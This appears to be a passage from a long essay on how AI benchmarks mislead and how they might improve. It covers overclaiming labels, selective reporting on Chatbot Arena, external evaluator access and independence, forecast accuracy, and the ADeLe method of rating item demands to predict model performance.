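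2. Researchers and companies gain more from top scores than from controls, replications or negative results, so few people correct these claims.
3. The field's judgement of its own progress towards general ability is therefore unreliable.

The conclusion could be false even if both premises are true. Companies might overclaim in their announcements while everyone who follows AI closely discounts those claims and judges progress well. The conclusion also leaves open whether the errors overstate or understate what AI systems can do. Most critics think poor testing makes the systems look more capable than they are, but it can also hide abilities they have.

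### Fifty years of the same complaint

In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973), Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, commented on a set of psychology papers. He admired the individual experiments but doubted that their results would ever combine into a theory of the mind. Each experiment addressed an either-or question, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. One of his remedies was to build a single program that could do many of the experimental tasks, or take a whole intelligence test. Language models now do roughly that. But Newell wanted a program whose workings would explain all the results together, and nobody can yet explain a language model's scores that way. Fifty benchmark scores with no theory to connect them have much the same problem as the experiments he criticized.

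McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, made fun of AI researchers, himself included, for "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code does. Someone who calls a routine UNDERSTAND has assumed what they needed to show. He advised calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that it implemented part of understanding. One of his targets was the General Problem Solver, a famous program that Newell had helped to write. According to Ireson-Paine's summary, he also mocked researchers for listing the faults of a program's first version and then behaving as if the second version existed, which discouraged others from doing the work. Still, McDermott ended by granting that most AI researchers "produce good work in spite of" the pitfalls.

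In *How Evaluation Guides AI Research* (1988), Paul Cohen and Adele Howe argued that an evaluation should show researchers how and why a method works, and so what to try next. They proposed questions for five stages of a project, from choosing a task to analysing the experiments, but researchers can answer few of those questions from a leaderboard score.

The complaint is about fifty years old, which suggests that the habits are hard to change. But in that time AI went from programs that McDermott could ridicule to systems that prove famous conjectures, so the habits didn't stop the field from making progress, though they may have made that progress hard to judge.

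### Names that promise too much

Benchmark labels are a current example of what McDermott called wishful mnemonics. In the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel discusses the table of results that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5. The table lists a score of 87% on GPQA as evidence of "graduate level reasoning", and other developers use similar labels. By McDermott's rule, the row should read "multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry". GPQA's makers wanted to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, not to measure reasoning.

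OpenAI's GDPval has a similar problem. It consists of self-contained tasks from many kinds of office jobs, and its makers hoped it would give early warning of automation. On Epoch AI's podcast, Tom Adamczewski says it doesn't seem to have done that, since productivity statistics haven't kept up with the scores. Greg Burnham replies that the makers were misled by "a pun in the name". He thinks a very high score shows that people can give AI written tasks that come with all the necessary documents, which is useful but falls well short of automating a job.

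Customers and officials also read these tables, which weakens the defense that a row heading is only shorthand and that experts know what GPQA contains. Reuel points out that the European Union's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk and so needs closer regulation.

Burnham objects, more convincingly, that overgeneralising has lately done little harm. Coding agents are useful for many tasks that don't resemble any public benchmark, possibly because developers train them on far more kinds of task than outsiders see. If so, people who inferred "good at programming" from a few coding scores went beyond their evidence but were roughly right. The first premise is true of labels like "graduate level reasoning", though such labels can still be correct.

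### What the field rewards

The best-documented case of selective reporting is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings using the Bradley-Terry model, in which

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of the time.

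*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the highest of that many scores can inflate the result a lot. Suppose all 27 versions have the same true rating, and their measured ratings vary by chance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 would on average be about two standard deviations above the true rating, so the published rating would be about 20 points too high. A rival that submitted only one version wouldn't have this advantage. Meta's versions probably did differ, so Meta may also have picked one that voters really preferred. But Arena didn't guarantee that the version it ranked was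 the one customers could use.

The large companies also got more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows how much a company could gain from such data, though it doesn't show that Google or OpenAI used it that way.

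Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and suspected that Arena was showing them to too few voters. The researchers disclose this conflict of interest. Cohere's stake in the rankings also prompted the investigation, so competition can expose abuses as well as encourage them. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites their findings and concludes that such leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. That may be true, but evidence of private testing and unequal access to data doesn't show it. Testing the claim would require comparing the votes with experts' judgements of the same answers.

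*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* documents that developers also change their methods from one report to the next. On AIME, the American mathematics contest, OpenAI reported the majority answer from 64 attempts for o1 and from eight for o3. By GPT-5 it had apparently dropped the voting and added tools. Anthropic has switched between averaging five and ten runs on GPQA. Some of these changes don't favor the newer model. A vote among eight answers is usually less accurate than a vote among 64, and averaging five runs instead of ten adds noise without raising the expected score. But readers who compare the published scores to see how fast models are improving will partly be measuring the changes in method.

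*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 papers from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. One found that only four of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks came with scripts for repeating the results, and that at most ten had multiple runs or tests of statistical significance. Another found that developers had reported the overlap between training and test data for only nine of 30 models. A third compared medical benchmarks with clinicians' stated needs and found none for the most urgently requested tasks.

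The review also describes a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. A control showed that it was mostly detecting the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with tubes, the model's performance fell by more than 20%.

Eriksson and colleagues collected papers by starting from well-cited critiques and following the citations, and they mostly left out papers that introduced new benchmarks. Their collection therefore shows what can go wrong but not how often. The counts of scripts and overlap reports are more informative, though they come from small samples from before 2025.

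In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell writes that academic culture discourages researchers from checking published results. She says conference reviewers dismiss replications as "incremental" and "lacking novelty". Researchers who find a dull explanation for an exciting result get a reputation as "AI deniers" and are told that their findings aren't worth publishing because AI is improving so fast. This is one scientist's testimony, and not all of her own experience supports it. As a student, she helped test her adviser's published hypothesis about genetic algorithms and found no support for it, and the work led to a series of papers. She also says that testing models on altered versions of test items is becoming more common.

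Bad incentives may not be the whole explanation. Bean, Hafner and colleagues point out in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that evaluators used to measure simple things, such as accuracy at reading handwritten digits, and now have to measure "reasoning" and "harmlessness". The job got much harder within a decade, and the methods haven't caught up. Reuel says the only good guidance she could find when she set out to build a benchmark was one blog post. She and her colleagues have since published 46 recommended practices and a checklist that many benchmark makers use. Such advice should help if ignorance was much of the problem, but if the incentives are at fault, companies will go on choosing their best scores to report even as benchmark makers fill in the checklist.

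### Whether outsiders can check

Outsiders could correct these faults if they had enough access and independence. However, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) write in a law journal that the companies that build and sell AI are also among the main designers and promoters of its evaluations, and that the same results serve as advertising and as evidence about whether to regulate. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims still rest on tests run by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose.

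Assessors often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time, all of which can make their work less rigorous, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

Evaluators, like developers, need to keep some information private, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. To test a closed model on private items, an evaluator usually has to send the items to the developer's computers. Unless a contract or technical barrier stops the developer from keeping them, the items may no longer be private when the next model is tested.

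In September 2026, the heads of several leading companies promised to host "embedded" evaluators. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes these as independent assessors whose access to systems, staff and documents is much like an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

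Even full access wouldn't settle much by itself. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title and discusses how to make sure the results of such access are useful. METR saw internal data at Anthropic, but its published assessment contains redactions, so everyone else has to take METR's judgement on trust. An evaluator inside a company still needs to test a claim that could turn out false, and needs something to compare the results with and permission to publish them.

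Evaluators also need to be independent. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), says that AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's detailed standard has large gaps. For example, it doesn't cover pending job offers, and it can't stop an evaluator from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. These temptations are real, but they don't show that anyone has softened a finding. METR disclosed the redactions, which an evaluator anxious to please might have kept quiet.

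### The case for the defence

Singh and colleagues, who are among the critics, concede that leaderboards have played a pivotal role in driving technological progress. After AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, other groups built similar networks and found that these worked on their own problems too. Hardt stresses that model rankings on ImageNet also held up on new test sets, even though the field had done little to guard against overfitting.

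Open competition can replace some of the formal replication that Mitchell finds lacking. If a new training method works only for its inventors, others who try it lose time and computing power and drop it, so the method disappears even if nobody publishes the failure.

This filter works on methods that people can copy, but it does little to correct descriptions of what a system can do. An engineer who adopts a bad training method finds out quickly, but wrongly calling a GPQA score "graduate level reasoning" doesn't break any product. The filter is also weaker than it was in 2012, because the leading developers now keep many of their methods secret.

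Epoch AI's team defends benchmarks against a different worry, that AI systems master them too quickly for anyone to measure progress. Burnham's favourite counterexample is GPQA. Its makers finished it in late 2023, before today's reasoning models, and by his account it wasn't saturated until the winter of 2025. He credits the effort that went into it, including having experts check one another's questions. He also argues that a test is worth having even if models ace it on release, because people then know the models can do that kind of work.

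Test designers can easily aim too low. Adamczewski designed MirrorCode to be very hard, but models could do many of its early tasks before he released it. He can make the tasks harder by choosing larger programs, up to some of the biggest ever written. Burnham adds that anyone who spends half a day failing to get an AI system to do something useful has found the start of a new benchmark.

Both men build benchmarks for a living, so they have reason to be hopeful, though Adamczewski concedes that benchmarks may now explain less of what people want to know. Their argument about the supply of hard tests is convincing. They don't answer the charge of overclaiming, because people can give a hard new test a misleading name as easily as an old one.

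### What the forecasts show

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that the forecasts were mostly too low. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. This is evidence against the view that tests exaggerated AI's progress, because people who trusted such tests should have expected too much.

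| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
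| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None |

The first three rows can't refute the charge, because they are test results themselves. If contamination or practice on similar tasks had inflated the scores, the scores would have beaten the forecasts in the same way. The other four rows are better evidence because they concern things outside the tests.

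To forecast what AI will do, people have to guess how high test scores will go and then what those scores will mean in the world. The charge is mainly about the second guess, and errors there can cancel errors in the first. Adamczewski says that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would be able to answer questions like GPQA's, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy and society than he saw when models were scoring around 50%. The last row of the table fits this. Scores rose far beyond the forecasts, yet the effects on GDP and employment were about as small as forecasters had expected. If they had known the scores in advance, many of them would probably have predicted bigger effects and been wrong, at least so far. Companies may need more time to put AI to use.

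In mathematics, by contrast, a test turned out to be a better guide than Todd thought. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027, partly because a model might do well on FrontierMath, whose answers are known, and still lack new ideas. That was a sound methodological reason to distrust the test.

How much each forecaster trusted the tests also matters. Superforecasters may have predicted slower progress than occurred because they gave benchmarks little weight. If so, their errors aren't evidence against the critics. Todd did extrapolate from past trends, but his forecasts were too slow partly because he placed many of them halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. On the S-curve behind the Epoch index, with a slope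 of 1, those steps are 0.7 and 0.8 units, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.2.

The people most impressed by AI expected slightly too much. Todd estimates that what company leaders predicted for the next six months took six to 18 months. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, so a development it placed a year away would have taken about 13 to 17 months. Such modest errors make it unlikely that tests created a large illusion of progress.

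Other reviews have found forecasters more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was almost exactly right for two of five benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and fairly close for two more. It was 20 points too low on the fifth, a hacking test called Cybench. Six years after a 2016 survey in which 352 experts predicted the dates of 32 milestones, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their predictions "just right" overall. Todd's 18 months were a period of unusually fast progress, so they are poor evidence that people always underestimate AI.

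A better test would ask forecasters for conditional predictions, such as what share of a company's legal memos AI will draft unaided if models reach 90% on a given legal benchmark. If models reached that score but drafted far fewer memos than predicted, the benchmark would have misled people, regardless of how accurately they had predicted the scores.

### Ranking, tracking and certifying

The field's testing habits are mostly good enough for ranking systems when everyone competes on the same terms and the gaps between scores are large. Arena didn't meet the first condition, because some companies had many more attempts than others. A two-point lead on a test with 66 tasks is too small to meet the second. Both problems are fairly easy to fix. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, limiting private versions and showing all models to voters fairly.

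Tracking progress over time is harder, because the tests, scaffolds and reporting methods all change along with the models. Scores have still given the right broad picture, rising steeply in mathematics and coding before real achievements in both. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, warns against both trusting evaluations and ignoring them, and over these 18 months ignoring them would have been the worse mistake. But the scores were a poor guide to how soon the economy would change, and sceptics were right to doubt that a model that does well on a profession's exam can do the profession's work.

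The critics' conclusion is strongest for claims that a system has general ability. Certifying general ability would require a stated range of tasks, controls for shortcuts and prior practice, a proper human baseline, and evaluators who can publish failures. As a partial check, Burnham suggests keeping one hidden benchmark of dull office work and another of new video games, and seeing whether scores on both rise together. He acknowledges that the check is weak because a developer might happen to buy training tasks that resemble one of the benchmarks.

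People who deny that a system has general ability need the same kind of evidence as people who claim it does. A low score may reflect a bad scaffold, broken test items or an unfamiliar format. Several low scores that sceptics cited in 2025 were out of date within a year.

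## Whether new techniques could change the science of AI

If today's tests are poor at showing what a system will do in new situations, better tests might change more than the leaderboards. The argument for expecting this has three steps:

1. Methods of testing steer research, because people work on whatever scores well.
2. Newer methods can explain why a system fails on an item and predict whether it will succeed on the next one, whereas benchmarks mostly rank systems.
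3. If researchers adopt these methods, they will ask different questions about AI and accept different evidence.

### Two tests that redirected research

In 1987, the US defence research agency DARPA ran its first benchmark of speech recognition. Many AI researchers were writing rules based on expert knowledge of the sounds and grammar of English. Their rivals used statistics to estimate from recordings which sounds and words tend to follow one another. Quanta Magazine reports that the most advanced AI of the time couldn't beat these supposedly "dumb" methods.

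The winning approach was older than DARPA's test. A group at IBM had worked on statistical speech recognition since the early 1970s, and computers had since become much faster. DARPA also supplied thousands of recorded sentences for training, which suited systems that learn from examples. The test added a common score, and DARPA could act on it because it paid for much of the research. Quanta Magazine also says the result helped bring on an "AI winter" that lasted about 25 years, but one test can explain only a little of that. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in the same year, and statistical methods kept improving throughout the winter.

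ImageNet's influence is easier to separate from other causes, because the contest had run twice before AlexNet won it in 2012. The earlier winners used visual features that engineers had designed by hand, and their error rates were 28% and 26%. AlexNet, a neural network with eight layers, cut the error rate to about 15%, while the runner-up's was 26%.

AlexNet's basic design was old too. Researchers had trained smaller networks of this kind to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s. Training AlexNet on 1.2 million labelled photographs took about six days on two graphics processors, and would have been impossible on the computers of the 1980s. Networks trained on graphics processors had won smaller contests in 2011, including one on traffic signs, so the change would probably have come without ImageNet. The ImageNet contest sped it up by producing a result too lopsided for sceptics to ignore.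 But ImageNet supplied both the training data and the test, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

The first step of the argument therefore holds in a modest form: once data and hardware make a new method workable, a shared test can speed up its adoption. The same history gives less support to the third step, because both tests changed the field by ranking systems by their errors, without explaining why some systems did better than others.

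### Rating what each item demands

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is the most developed of the newer methods. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a preprint, and *Nature* published the final version in April 2026. ADeLe rates how much of each ability a test item demands, then uses a model's right and wrong answers to estimate how much of each ability the model has. Comparing these estimates with the demands of a new item gives a forecast of whether the model will answer it correctly and a reason for the forecast.

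The ratings use 18 written rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as attention and logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover features that make an item harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks or online, and volume is how long a competent person would need to complete it. For example, getting ten easy sums all correct is harder than getting one correct, but it takes no more skill at arithmetic. ADeLe also records the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

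Each rubric has levels from 0 to "5 or more", with three example items per level. To make the levels comparable across rubrics, the researchers link them to the share of people who could solve an item. Roughly, an item's level is the smallest number L for which a random group of 10ᴸ people would include at least one solver 95% of the time. At level 3 the group has 1,000 people, so between 0.3% and 3% of people could solve the item.

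OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned the levels by reading each item alongside each rubric and reasoning step by step. Nobody gave the items to random groups of people. GPT-4o produced 289,944 ratings for 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

### One item, from rating to forecast

The supplement to the *Nature* paper lists the levels for a question about a 58-year-old man, which appears to be a medical one:

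| Group | Levels |
|---|---|
| Attention and language | Attention 2, comprehension 3, expression 1 |
| Reasoning | Logic 3, quantities 2, abstraction 0, space 0 |
| Monitoring one's own thinking | Finding relevant information 2, critical thinking 2, knowing what one doesn't know 1 |
| Understanding other minds | 0 |
| Knowledge | Applied science 5, natural science 4, formal science 2, social science 0, everyday life 0 |
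| Other sources of difficulty | Atypicality 3, volume 2 |

The question's highest demand is for applied science, which includes medicine. A model that gets it wrong may lack the medical knowledge, so the failure is poor evidence about its logic. ADeLe therefore uses a question to estimate an ability only if none of the question's other demands is higher, so this one counts only towards the estimate for applied science.

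For each ability, ADeLe then calculates the share of these items that the model gets right at each level and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on 3,785 items. If testers added hundreds of copies of the level-5 items, the model's average score would fall from 62% to below 40%. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level wouldn't change. Adding other models to the comparison wouldn't change its ability either, though it could with item response theory.

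Suppose a model has an ability of 4 on every scale. On the logistic curve σ, its chance of meeting a demand at level d is σ(4 − d). That gives 27% for the question's applied science, 50% for its natural science, and at least 73% for each of the other demands. Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of averaging such chances into one forecast. Without a term for guessing, the geometric mean of the 18 chances is 81%. That seems far too high for a question that requires more medical knowledge than the model probably has. The average is high because the model easily meets many of the other demands.

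The main forecasts come instead from a random forest, a large set of decision trees trained on the model's earlier results. It takes the item's 18 levels and the figure for guessing as inputs and learns which combinations tend to lead to failure. Training takes about four seconds per model.

### How accurate the forecasts are

The researchers tested forecasts for 15 models on items from familiar tasks, from tasks left out of the training data, and from benchmarks left out entirely. The table shows how often each predictor gives a higher chance of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The averages give stronger models more weight.

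| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the text of the items | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Random forest using word patterns | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's rating of overall difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

ADeLe's advantage over the first two alternatives grows as items get less familiar. Its predicted success rates are also fairly reliable, differing from the actual rates by about 4 percentage points on average even on new benchmarks.

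The last row is a tougher comparison, based on ratings the team got by asking GPT-4o how difficult each question was. On new benchmarks, predictions from that single rating achieved about four-fifths of ADeLe's improvement over guessing. The team also found that six of ADeLe's 19 numbers predicted success on new benchmarks almost as well as all 19. The forecasts are therefore good evidence that a model can judge how hard a question is, but weaker evidence that these 18 scales are the right ones.

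Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a general audience, reports a forecasting accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o, even on unfamiliar tasks. This appears to be the score of 0.88 for forecasts of GPT-4o's performance on familiar tasks, which isn't the percentage of forecasts that were correct. On new benchmarks, the score fell to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, the strongest model in the study.

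### What the profiles explain

ADeLe's explanations may be more useful than its forecasts. One small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek gets nearly everything right on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, it got 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. People could cite these scores to argue either that the model can reason or that it can't. According to ADeLe's ratings, the easy olympiad problems mostly demand level 3 in logic and quantitative reasoning, while more of the hard ones demand level 4. The model's ability lies between those levels, so a small increase in difficulty causes a large drop in its score.

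Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) credits the study with resolving the debate over whether AI can reason. The study removes one source of confusion, because the two sides often cite tests of very different difficulty. But the profiles don't show how a model gets its answers. A model that solved the ConceptARC puzzles with unintended rules would still get credit for abstraction if its grids were correct. Detecting those rules still takes experiments that change one feature of an item at a time.

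The ratings also show when a test measures more than its makers intended. RIMO has one set of olympiad problems with numerical answers and another that requires proofs. Its makers attributed the lower scores on the proofs to weak mathematical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that the two sets demand similar levels of reasoning, but that the proofs demand much more skill in written expression. The proofs are also graded more strictly. A Chinese civil service exam that researchers use as a test of logic also demands considerable use of most of the other abilities. Mixed items like these may partly explain why Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models so similarly.

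### Weak points

Relying on a language model to assign the levels is risky. To check the ratings, five people rated 900 items, with three people per item, and met to settle their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the group averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is good. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed the forecasts.

All five raters helped write the paper, however, and they acknowledged that some items were beyond their expertise. When they agreed with GPT-4o about a hard medical question, both the raters and the model may have been wrong. The ratings can also put a demand in the wrong category. For "What are the results of fertilization?", people gave applied science a 0 and GPT-4o gave it a 4, probably because people saw the question as natural science.

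The levels may not correspond to how many people can solve an item, either. GPT-4o and the raters both gave level 2 to a question about how long a 4 cm by 6 cm picture becomes when enlarged to a width of 10 cm. By the paper's rule, at most about a quarter of people could solve it, which seems low for a school exercise with ten answer options. Researchers could check the lower levels by giving the items to a few thousand people.

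The choice of scales is open to question too. They draw on research into human, animal and machine cognition, and the *ADELE technical blog* defends choosing them in advance on the grounds that all cognitive tasks share common foundations. This avoids a problem with factor analysis, which can give different results as models change. In two studies a few months apart, the first found three factors behind language models' scores and the second found one. But a list chosen in advance can leave out something that matters for machines. ADeLe so far covers only text, not vision, hearing or long tasks in which a system has to act. Researchers could look for missing abilities by adding scales and checking whether the forecasts improve.

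The models in the study are also old. The strongest, o1, dates from 2024 and got 84% of the items right. Few items were hard enough to show its limits, so any ability score above 5 depends heavily on the curve's built-in assumption that success falls to zero by level 20. Today's best models would probably get almost everything right, so their profiles would depend more on that assumption than on their actual abilities.

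Zhou and colleagues plan to add harder items and a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10. That would help, but the definition of a level stops working at about 10, because level 10 would require a group of ten billion people, more than there are on Earth. The definition also gives no level to a conjecture that no human has proved, and AI systems have now proved several of those.

### Later uses and a rival method

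Researchers have begun to use the ratings in other ways. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to choose smaller sets of test items, which makes evaluation cheaper. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses them to study propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends using the scales to follow progress because METR's time horizon combines every kind of difficulty into one measure.

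These uses show interest in ADeLe, but forecasting results that nobody has seen would be a stricter test. An outside team could publish forecasts for a current model before a new benchmark comes out, then compare their accuracy with that of forecasts based on a single difficulty rating.

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) extends item response theory for coding agents by treating an agent's ability as the sum of a contribution from its model and one from its scaffold. Suppose model A has an ability of 2.0 in scaffold X, while model B has 1.0 in X and 1.5 in scaffold Y. Moving from X to Y adds 0.5 to B's ability, so A should reach 2.5 in Y. Forecasts for untested pairs of model and scaffold were very accurate, at least on benchmarks where other agents had already attempted the tasks.

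GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 ran in different scaffolds on Terminal-Bench. If testers also ran a few models in both scaffolds, they could estimate how much of any gap in scores came from the model. That estimate could be wrong if a developer had trained its model to work especially well in its own scaffold.

Some new benchmarks already report the difficulty of each task on the same scale as the ability of each agent. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) does this for 12 agents and 48 computer science research tasks. The best agent passed 58% of its runs, and no agent passed any of the 16 hardest tasks. A shared scale lets readers see how much room a test has left before it saturates, which an average score shows less clearly.

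### What adoption would require

All these methods require data on which items each system got right, but developers usually publish only totals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper from April, proposes that anyone who reports benchmark results should also release the data for each item in a standard format. Each record would include the item, the exact input the model received, the model's settings, its response and the score. To show that this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 items.

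The proposal is worth adopting even if ADeLe proves unhelpful. With item-level data, readers could tell whether one model's 3-point lead over another is more than chance. They could also look for broken items, such as those that strong models fail and weak ones pass, and see sooner when a test has stopped being useful. The paper gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a test of offensive output. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish between versions of GPT, but it remained popular after 2024.

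Releasing test items makes it easier for them to end up in training data. According to the position paper, this problem is manageable compared with the harm of relying on poorly validated tests. ADeLe's random forest needs only the levels and the scores, so a developer could partly solve the problem by publishing those and keeping the text private. Outsiders then couldn't check the levels or spot a faulty question, so an independent auditor would have to see the full items.

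Researchers would also need to agree on the scales. The existing ratings come from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and another version might rate the same items slightly differently. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* invites others to share results, rate new benchmarks and add levels or scales. That is a good way to improve a research tool, but two laboratories can't compare profiles if each has changed the rubrics. Somebody would have to maintain an official version and re-rate the old items whenever it changed.

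A more basic objection is that developers turn every good test into a training target, as Goodhart's law predicts. A developer could raise a model's ability profile by training it on thousands of items like those in ADeLe. The higher profile would be accurate if the model had really improved, because it would then also do better on new items with similar demands. Otherwise, forecasts based on the profile would be too optimistic, and anyone could discover this by testing the model on new items. This gives ADeLe some protection that an ordinary leaderboard lacks, but only if people keep writing new items and publishing the forecasts that fail.

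It isn't clear who would make developers take part. DARPA could impose a common test in 1987 because it funded the laboratories, whereas today's leading developers raise their own money. A profile of 18 numbers is also harder to advertise than first place on a leaderboard. Customers might have more reason to want a profile. A hospital deciding which questions to pass to an AI system, for example, gets more from a forecast for each question than from a ranking. Microsoft also suggests ADeLe as a possible standard for policymaking and security audits, and a regulator could require item-level results even without using the scales.

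### Measuring temperature before understanding it

Scientists began measuring temperature long before they understood what it was, so it may also be possible to measure intelligence without a theory of what it is.

In the early 1600s, people built instruments in which air expanded as it warmed, though nobody knew what heat was. A century later, Daniel Fahrenheit gave his thermometers a fixed scale, with human body temperature as one of its reference points. Around 1760, the chemist Joseph Black noticed that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat while the reading of a thermometer in it stays the same. This showed that heat and temperature are different things, which would have been very hard to establish without a thermometer.

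Lewis compares today's AI measures to thermometers with different fluids, which still disagreed. But scientists made progress on that problem before they had a good theory. In the 1840s, the physicist Victor Regnault checked whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely, so he preferred air. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance, which then let physicists correct even the best air thermometers.

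This history suggests that AI researchers needn't wait for a theory, and that imperfect measurements can help produce one. Like Fahrenheit's early scale, ADeLe uses people as its reference point. Researchers could borrow Regnault's check by estimating a model's abilities from two sets of items with no benchmark in common and seeing whether the results agree. Zhou and colleagues ran a weaker check, getting nearly the same profiles from a subset of 6,179 items drawn from the same 20 benchmarks as the full set. Since ADeLe's forecasts for o1 got much worse on new benchmarks, the stricter check might well show disagreement.

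The comparison with temperature has limits. Even without a thermometer, people could observe that a hot object and a cold one placed together end up equally warm, so scientists could check their instruments against a natural process. There is no equivalent way to tell which of two AI systems is more intelligent. One may be better at law and the other at programming, so ranking them depends on how much weight someone gives to each skill.

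### One quantity or several

Intelligence may therefore not be one quantity, in which case no improvement in the instruments would produce a single correct scale. Better tests could still be useful by separating the parts of intelligence, just as Black's thermometer helped to show that what people had loosely called heat was two quantities.

ADeLe's results suggest that some abilities can be improved separately. Making a model larger mainly adds to its knowledge, while training it to reason at length mainly improves its logic, quantitative reasoning and abstraction. Small models trained to imitate a larger reasoning model gain much of its reasoning ability but little of its knowledge. Reasoning models also did better at understanding other minds, though that finding is based on only about 300 items. If developers can improve one ability without improving another, a single score can't show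 differences that matter to users.

A single difficulty rating predicted success on new benchmarks almost as well as the full set of scales. Most of the items were short written questions, so this result may not hold for work that takes days or involves other people. If it does, one number would be enough for many forecasts, and the separate scales would be useful mainly for explaining failures and deciding how to fix them.
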